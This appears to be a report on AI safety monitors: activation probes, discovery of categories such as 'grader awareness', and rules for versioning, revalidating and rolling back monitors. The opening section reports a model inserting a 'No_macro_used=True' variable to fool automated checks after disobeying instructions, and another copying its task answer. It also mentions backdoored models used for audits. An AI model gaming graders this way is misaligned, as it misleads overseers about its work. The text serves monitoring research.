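"Grader awareness" shows how studying a model's activations can lead to a new category. In April, Anthropic described it as rare and gave two examples. In one, Mythos Preview used macros against instructions and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. Its visible text didn't mention a grader, but the translation tool's output described the variable as a trick to fool automated checks. By June, grader awareness had its own part of the system card and two subcategories. "Nominal" awareness means the model only represents that something will grade its work, and "exploitative" awareness means it also considers how to please the grader.

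The translation tool sometimes produces false content, so Anthropic also checked the category without relying on it alone. It built probes from pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they mentioned grading, and these gave higher scores to the transcripts the tool had marked. It then weakened the directions for grader awareness during coding tasks, and the model did less of three things Anthropic believed the graders had been rewarding, such as announcing that it had followed the instructions. Finally, it found little grader awareness in transcripts from real internal use. Together these results are fairly good evidence that the category describes something real in that model, although the experiments used a different version from the released one.

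Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and didn't find it. Either the autoencoders' dictionary of features had no such feature, or the method of naming features missed it. A taxonomy built only from that dictionary would have lacked the category.

The opposite mistake is to accept a feature because its name sounds convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that autoencoders and probes can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found "social emotions" in a dead salmon. A candidate category should therefore do clearly better than what the same procedure finds in a random network. Names can also mislead in working monitors. In June, Anthropic's probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the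 model had copied the answer to its task.

A developer can also look for new categories by comparing two models. After fine-tuning, each neuron in the updated model still corresponds to one in the original, so Shone and Dunlap could compare them one by one. They used models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, so they already knew what the behaviours were. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviours.

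Separately trained models have no such correspondence between neurons. A developer could train a dictionary on each and look for features that only the new model has, but most of these might be noise. Suppose that 75% of the new model's features have no match in the old model's dictionary, but neither do 70% of the features in a second dictionary trained on the old model with another seed. Most of the apparent difference between the models could then come from the dictionary training. The developer therefore needs the second dictionary as a control, and only features that recur across several seeds are worth reviewing.

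*BehaviorBox* (2025) avoids the problem by not using the models' activations. Its autoencoder takes as input a representation of each word in context and the probabilities that the language models gave that word. The features can then identify narrow kinds of text on which one model does better than another. If a new model had become much better at predicting exploit code, the features might show it, and a person could then decide whether the existing cyber category covers it. But such a comparison shows only differences between the models, so it will miss a danger that the old model already had and nobody had listed.

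## How should monitors and their categories be versioned, and revisions checked?

Whether a category comes from a policy document or from a pattern inside a model, the developer has a definition and a detector that change at different times. Medical coders and software engineers have established rules for versioning definitions and programs, but activation monitors are too new to have such rules. Any versioning scheme for them is therefore a proposal, which has to borrow the established rules and add what the experiments on stale probes suggest.

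### The version record

The developer would write a record each time a monitor goes into use. Some of its fields come from medical vocabularies, which normally include permanent identifiers, dated definitions and pointers to successors. Some others come from *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which has an eight-part "contract" for activation monitors. In it, the developer states, for instance, what the monitor predicts and which cases set its threshold. The contract covers a single evaluation, so it has no field for a successor.

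| Field | Invented example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent category identifier | C-0417, "cyber misuse" | Established practice |
| Definition | Full text, version 1.2.0, 3 November 2026 | Established practice |
| Target and unit | The user's request, counted once per conversation | Proposed in the contract |
| Reference set | Set 12: 10,000 conversations with labels under version 1.2.0 | Inference |
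| Model checkpoint | The exact weights and the prompt format | Inference |
| Layer and detector | Layer 20, file of probe weights | Inference |
| Threshold | 1.42, which flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations in set 12 | Proposed in the contract |
| Known failures | Misses about 40% of attacks disguised as fiction | Inference |
| Successor | None yet | Established practice |

The record needs the exact checkpoint because companies change models without renaming them. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that its comparison figures for earlier models "may vary" because they came from the latest versions of those models. The record should also include the prompt format. Shire and Kim tested an update to the chat version of Llama 3 that also added default text to every prompt, so they couldn't separate the effect of that text from that of the new weights.

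A monitor's threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which traffic was used to set it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Reflection AI built for its own model. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in one collection, and at those thresholds it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.7% of harmless questions about security.

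Whether false flags are counted per message or per conversation matters just as much. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations.

Some companies already keep part of such a record. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra includes a dated change log (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, 19 days after the model's release, the company corrected results on a health test because it had run the test with the wrong settings. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone who copied a figure from the report in early September can use the log to find out why it no longer matches the current version.

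### New identifier or new version number?

Software engineers face a similar choice when they change a program that other programs rely on. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used standard, gives each release three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The last number goes up for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature that breaks nothing, and the first for a change that may break other people's programs. Nobody may alter a version after its release, so even a correction gets a new number. OBO Foundry's *Principle* on versioning has the same rule for biological vocabularies.

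For a category, the equivalent of breaking a program is making an existing label wrong. An editor can test for this by relabelling the reference set under the new wording and counting the labels that change. The following rules are an inference from that comparison:

| Change | Category | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| An editor clarifies the wording and no label changes | 1.2.0 becomes 1.2.1 | Stays the same |
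| An editor adds a subcategory and all old labels stay correct | 1.2.1 becomes 1.3.0 | Add a detector for the subcategory |
| Reviewers meet a new kind of attack that the definition already covers | Stays the same | Add cases to the reference set and retest |
| An editor moves the boundary and labels change | New identifier | New detector |
| An editor splits the category | Two new identifiers | Two new detectors |
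| The developer changes the threshold or the model | Stays the same | New monitor version |

The third row follows an established rule, OBO Foundry's *Principle* on the stability of terms. In its example, a study finds 2,000 new members of a class of proteins, but the class keeps its identifier because its definition still refers to the same kind of thing.

The rule in the fourth row is stricter than software practice. SemVer would keep the program's name and raise the first version number. OBO Foundry, which coordinates vocabularies for biology, requires a new identifier whenever a revised definition would substantially change what a term refers to. OBO Foundry's *Newsletter Issue 8* (2025) announced the rule's approval in June 2025. The stricter rule is better for safety categories because people tend to leave out version numbers when they search a log or draw a chart.

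If a code's meaning changes between versions, different kinds of records can end up under the same code. For example, *LOINC*, a catalogue of codes for laboratory tests and clinical documents, is supposed to keep its meanings stable. But according to *The Necessity of Interoperability to Uncover the Full Potential of Digital Health*, code 18682-5 stood for an attachment to an ambulance insurance claim in one release and for an emergency medicine note in a later one, so a search for the code would return both.

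New identifiers also have drawbacks. Cimino counted changing a code as a bad reason for revising a vocabulary, because a new code for an old meaning breaks the history for no benefit. A policy team that moves a boundary every month would also create twelve identifiers a year. The developer can keep "cyber misuse" as a heading for all of them, so that one search finds them. It might also decide in advance that a revision needs a new identifier only if it changes the labels of at least, say, 1% of a category's cases. OBO Foundry lets its editors decide what "substantially" means.

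Testing the labels also catches definitions that depend on the outside world, such as Anthropic's "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which covers fewer flaws as other models improve. An editor could prevent this narrowing by putting a date in the definition, as in "flaws that models available on 1 November 2026 cannot easily find". Changing the date would then count as a revision.

When a category is retired, its record needs a pointer to its successor or possible successors. MITRE's pointers each lead to a single successor, while OBO Foundry uses two kinds, "replaced by" for an exact replacement and "consider" for terms that might fit. A split category needs "consider" pointers, because a program can't determine which of the new categories an old case belongs to.

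### What should start a review, and who decides?

Having software flag changes and people decide what to do about them is established practice in medicine. *Microorganisms Linked to Health Care–Associated Infections* describes the list of microbes that American hospitals use to report infections. With each new release of SNOMED CT, software flags the microbes whose entries have changed or become inactive, and specialists review them.

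A developer of monitors could use these triggers:

- **Fine-tuning.** Duan recommends revalidating monitors by default after any change to a model's weights.
- **A new model.** Every activation monitor needs a new detector or a conversion.
- **An incident.** Reviewers ask whether the definition, the detector or the threshold failed.
- **A policy change.** An editor checks which labels it alters.
- **Growth of "other".** Reviewers look for a missing category.

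Some of these checks can run without new labels. Shire and Kim used the average and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts, before and after an update, to estimate how much the false positive rate had changed. This caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised a false alarm in 10% of the rest. A check based on AUROC caught 2%. Counting the flags on the stored prompts worked about as well as the estimate.

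Deciding when conversations labelled "other" warrant a new category takes judgement. If the label's share of flagged conversations doubled between two releases with the same named categories, reviewers might read 100 of the conversations labelled "other". They might then propose a new category if a quarter described the same harm. One case should be enough to propose a category for a harm as severe as a biological weapon.

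Anyone should be able to propose a change, as they can with the Dewey Decimal Classification and the ICD. Approving changes needs more care, because a product team under pressure to reduce false flags has a reason to narrow a category. A standing committee is one solution. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* reports that an international network of health researchers set up such a committee to prioritise vocabulary updates, after members found that updates altered the lists of codes their studies relied on.

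### How Uber revises its guardrails

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, give a detailed account of such a process at Uber. The company runs AI assistants with narrow jobs and checks every message to and from them with a language model. The model reads a list of what the assistant may do and, in some setups, a list of what it must refuse. Revising the guardrail means editing these lists, so the process doesn't include retraining a probe. It has seven steps:

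1. Staff copy the active policy and edit only the copy.
2. They divide the example conversations into a discovery pool and held-out pools. Near-duplicates and variants of one attack campaign stay together, so that the test doesn't contain close copies of the examples behind the revision.
3. An offline "proposer" groups the errors in the discovery pool and suggests edits.
4. The new policy must meet preset limits on three held-out pools, one of clear cases, one of attacks and difficult cases, and one from live traffic.
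5. An independent human reviewer decides whether to approve it.
6. The new policy runs in shadow mode, scoring a sample of live traffic without affecting users.
7. It then takes effect for a limited share of traffic. If something goes wrong, staff stop the rollout and keep or restore the old policy.

The proposer can't change labels or the active policy, and it can't approve its own suggestions. If it could change labels, it could remove an error by relabeling the wrong answer as correct.

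To label live traffic, Uber has a stronger model judge each conversation without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both models may make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues warn against treating the share of blocked messages, or the share on which the old and new policies differ, as an error rate.

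On Uber's benchmark, one round of revision cut the share of wrongly approved messages from 9.9% to 4.7%, while the share wrongly blocked stayed just under 4%. But the errors that guided this revision came from the same benchmark, which Uber's own rules for live policies would not allow. Pal and colleagues also added a separate held-out check. They report wrongly blocking under 1% and wrongly allowing under 2% in production, but they give no earlier figures to show how much the process contributed.

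An AI developer could adopt nearly all of this for activation monitors. The draft would contain new probe weights and a threshold as well as new text, and the tests would have to run on the model that the probe reads.

### Separating a new definition from a new model

Revisions are hardest to check when the category definitions and the model change together. Shire and Kim left successive releases of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because Meta had changed its categories along with the model.

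In an invented example, a developer widens "cyber misuse" in the week it replaces its model. The widened category gets a new identifier, C-0533. The developer takes 10,000 fixed conversations that it has not used for training and runs them through both models. It trains a detector for each definition on each model, making four in all, and chooses the four thresholds by the same rule. The detectors flag these numbers of conversations:

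| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 200 | 170 |
| New definition | 260 | 230 |

Dividing each figure by the 200 flags of the old system gives comparability ratios like those for causes of death:

new model alone: 170 / 200 = 0.85

new definition alone: 260 / 200 = 1.30

both changes: 230 / 200 = 1.15

The wider definition added 30%, and the change of model offset half of that increase. A developer who ran only the old and new systems would see a 15% rise and might take that as the effect of the wider definition.

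If the two effects multiplied, the new system would flag 200 × 0.85 × 1.30 = 221 conversations. It flags 230, about 1.04 times as many. This difference is the interaction between the two changes, and it is too small to matter here. It disappears if the developer adds the effects instead of multiplying them, because the new model removes 30 flags under either definition and 200 − 30 + 60 = 230. A large interaction would be a reason to look for a kind of request that only one of the four detectors handles badly.

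### Why the flags need labels

The fall from 200 flags to 170 could be good or bad news. Suppose 180 of the 10,000 conversations are true cases under the old definition:

| Monitor, old definition | True cases caught | False flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 160 | 40 | 89% | 80% |
| New model, if the monitor is worse | 130 | 40 | 72% | 76% |
| New model, if the monitor is better | 160 | 10 | 89% | 94% |

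Determining which of the last two rows is true requires labeling all the conversations, including those that no detector flagged, under both definitions. At two minutes each, rereading all 10,000 would take about 333 hours, but if only 600 are close enough to the boundary for the new wording to affect them, rereading those would take 20 hours.

Those borderline conversations have to stay in the set because a revision mostly affects them. Alfano and colleagues had a language model label their data by answering a series of policy questions. When the answers left the verdict uncertain, they gave the passage no label and excluded it from their tests. That is reasonable for training a probe, but not for checking a revision.

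For a category that describes the model's own behaviour, such as "gives harmful cyber assistance", the developer also needs labelled replies from the new model. Alfano and colleagues label requests and replies separately, since a model may refuse a harmful request. If the new model refuses more often, the monitor may raise fewer flags because the model behaves better, even though the monitor works as well as before.

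Long conversations make this harder because a user's second message often responds to the model's first answer. If the new model answers differently, the rest of the stored conversation no longer fits. The developer can compare first answers only, or have another model play the user, which makes the test less like real use.

### How many cases are enough?

If a monitor catches 90 of 100 true cases, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If it catches 360 of 400, the interval narrows to 87% to 93%. A test set with 100 true cases can therefore reveal a large drop in recall but may miss a drop of a few points.

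Comparing two monitors case by case gives more information than comparing their percentages. Suppose the old monitor catches 90 of 100 cases and the new one catches 82. If the new monitor loses eight cases that the old one caught and gains none, chance would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time. If it loses 14 and gains six, the totals are the same, but chance would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. So the developer should store the result for every case along with the totals.

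Low false positive rates need far more cases. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test on 3,000 harmless conversations would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A clean result on 3,000 conversations therefore only shows that the rate is probably below about 0.1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the general formula for the number of harmless cases, m, that a developer needs to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the rate stays below a limit α:

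m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This comes to 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Alfano and colleagues found that three general language models, at their stricter setting, flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Using a slightly more cautious method, they calculate that the true rate of false flags could still be as high as 0.12%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that would mean 1,200 false flags daily.

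The cases must also be independent, so 3,000 conversations from 50 users provide less evidence than the formula assumes. One of the tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases, but even a 10% limit requires 29. The monitor's rules therefore set no threshold. A developer in that position should write "not established" in the record.

### Switching over and switching back

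After a model update, the developer first resets the monitor's threshold using stored harmless prompts, then checks recall on labelled attacks, because the reset may not restore recall.

Next, the developer runs the old and new monitors side by side. This is simple for a text classifier, because both versions can take the same conversation as input. An old probe needs the old model's activations, so the developer has to run a sample of conversations through both models.

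The sample has to be large because flags are rare. Anthropic's two-stage system for weapons questions flagged about 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. At that rate, collecting 100 flags takes about 200,000 exchanges, or 20 days for a developer that samples 10,000 a day. Shadow running also can't show how users respond to a block, for example by rewording their requests, so a limited rollout is still necessary.

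Rollback works only if the developer decides beforehand what would justify it. For example, the developer might restore the old version if recall on the reference set falls below 85%, or if false flags exceed 0.2% of harmless traffic. Uber can restore an old policy by changing a configuration, but an old probe is useless without its old model. A developer that can't bring the model back needs another fallback, such as a text classifier that works with either model. Flags from a failed rollout should keep the version number of the monitor that produced them, so analysts can exclude them later.

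### What to do with old records

If an old conversation's text still exists, the developer can score it again under the new definition. The developer should keep the old verdict alongside the new one, because it explains why the system blocked somebody at the time. But many companies delete conversations. Uber, for example, keeps only a sample for refining its guardrails, limits access to it, and deletes it after a set period.

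When the text is no longer available, only totals can be adjusted. Suppose the old system made 6,000 cyber flags in October and the new one made 7,100 in November, a raw increase of 18%. Multiplying October's total by 1.15 gives 6,900, which reduces the increase to 3%.

Even that 3% may be noise. Suppose that, of the 10,000 test conversations, the new system flagged 40 that the old system hadn't and stopped flagging ten that it had. The difference of 30 has a margin of error of about 14, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.22. October's adjusted total would then lie between roughly 6,500 and 7,300, a range that includes November's 7,100. As with deaths, the ratio also depends on the mix of cases, so it may be wrong for a particular country or type of customer.

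### Is this too expensive when models change every few months?

The pace of releases makes this a serious objection. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, and the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Twenty days of parallel running would take up almost a third of the 69 days between the last two. Training also takes a lot of data. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages for one category and one model, and their results were still improving as they added more.

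But much of that cost doesn't recur, because labels on requests stay valid for the next model, so only the behaviour categories will remain expensive to maintain.

The developer can also avoid some comparisons by changing the definition and the model at different times. If it introduces the new definition on the old model and replaces the model a month later, it needs only three of the four combinations of definition and model, and it can compare results before and after each change.

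Not every monitor needs the full procedure. Duan suggests predicting which monitors an update will damage, trying to repair them without labels, and using labels to retrain only those that are still stale. Duan's predictor helped little with an unfamiliar model, so after replacing a model it makes more sense to sort monitors by how much harm a missed case could do. Monitors for biological weapons and cyber attacks would get the full comparison and a parallel run. A monitor for a category such as spam might get a new threshold and a test on 100 labelled cases.

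Urgent changes need a faster route, since a developer that discovers a dangerous jailbreak can't wait 20 days to block it. It could release a temporary version at once, with an expiry date, and run the comparison afterwards. WHO did something similar when it assigned emergency codes to COVID-19. Developers should still fill in the version record immediately, because it takes only minutes and nobody can do the comparison later without the old weights, threshold and definition.
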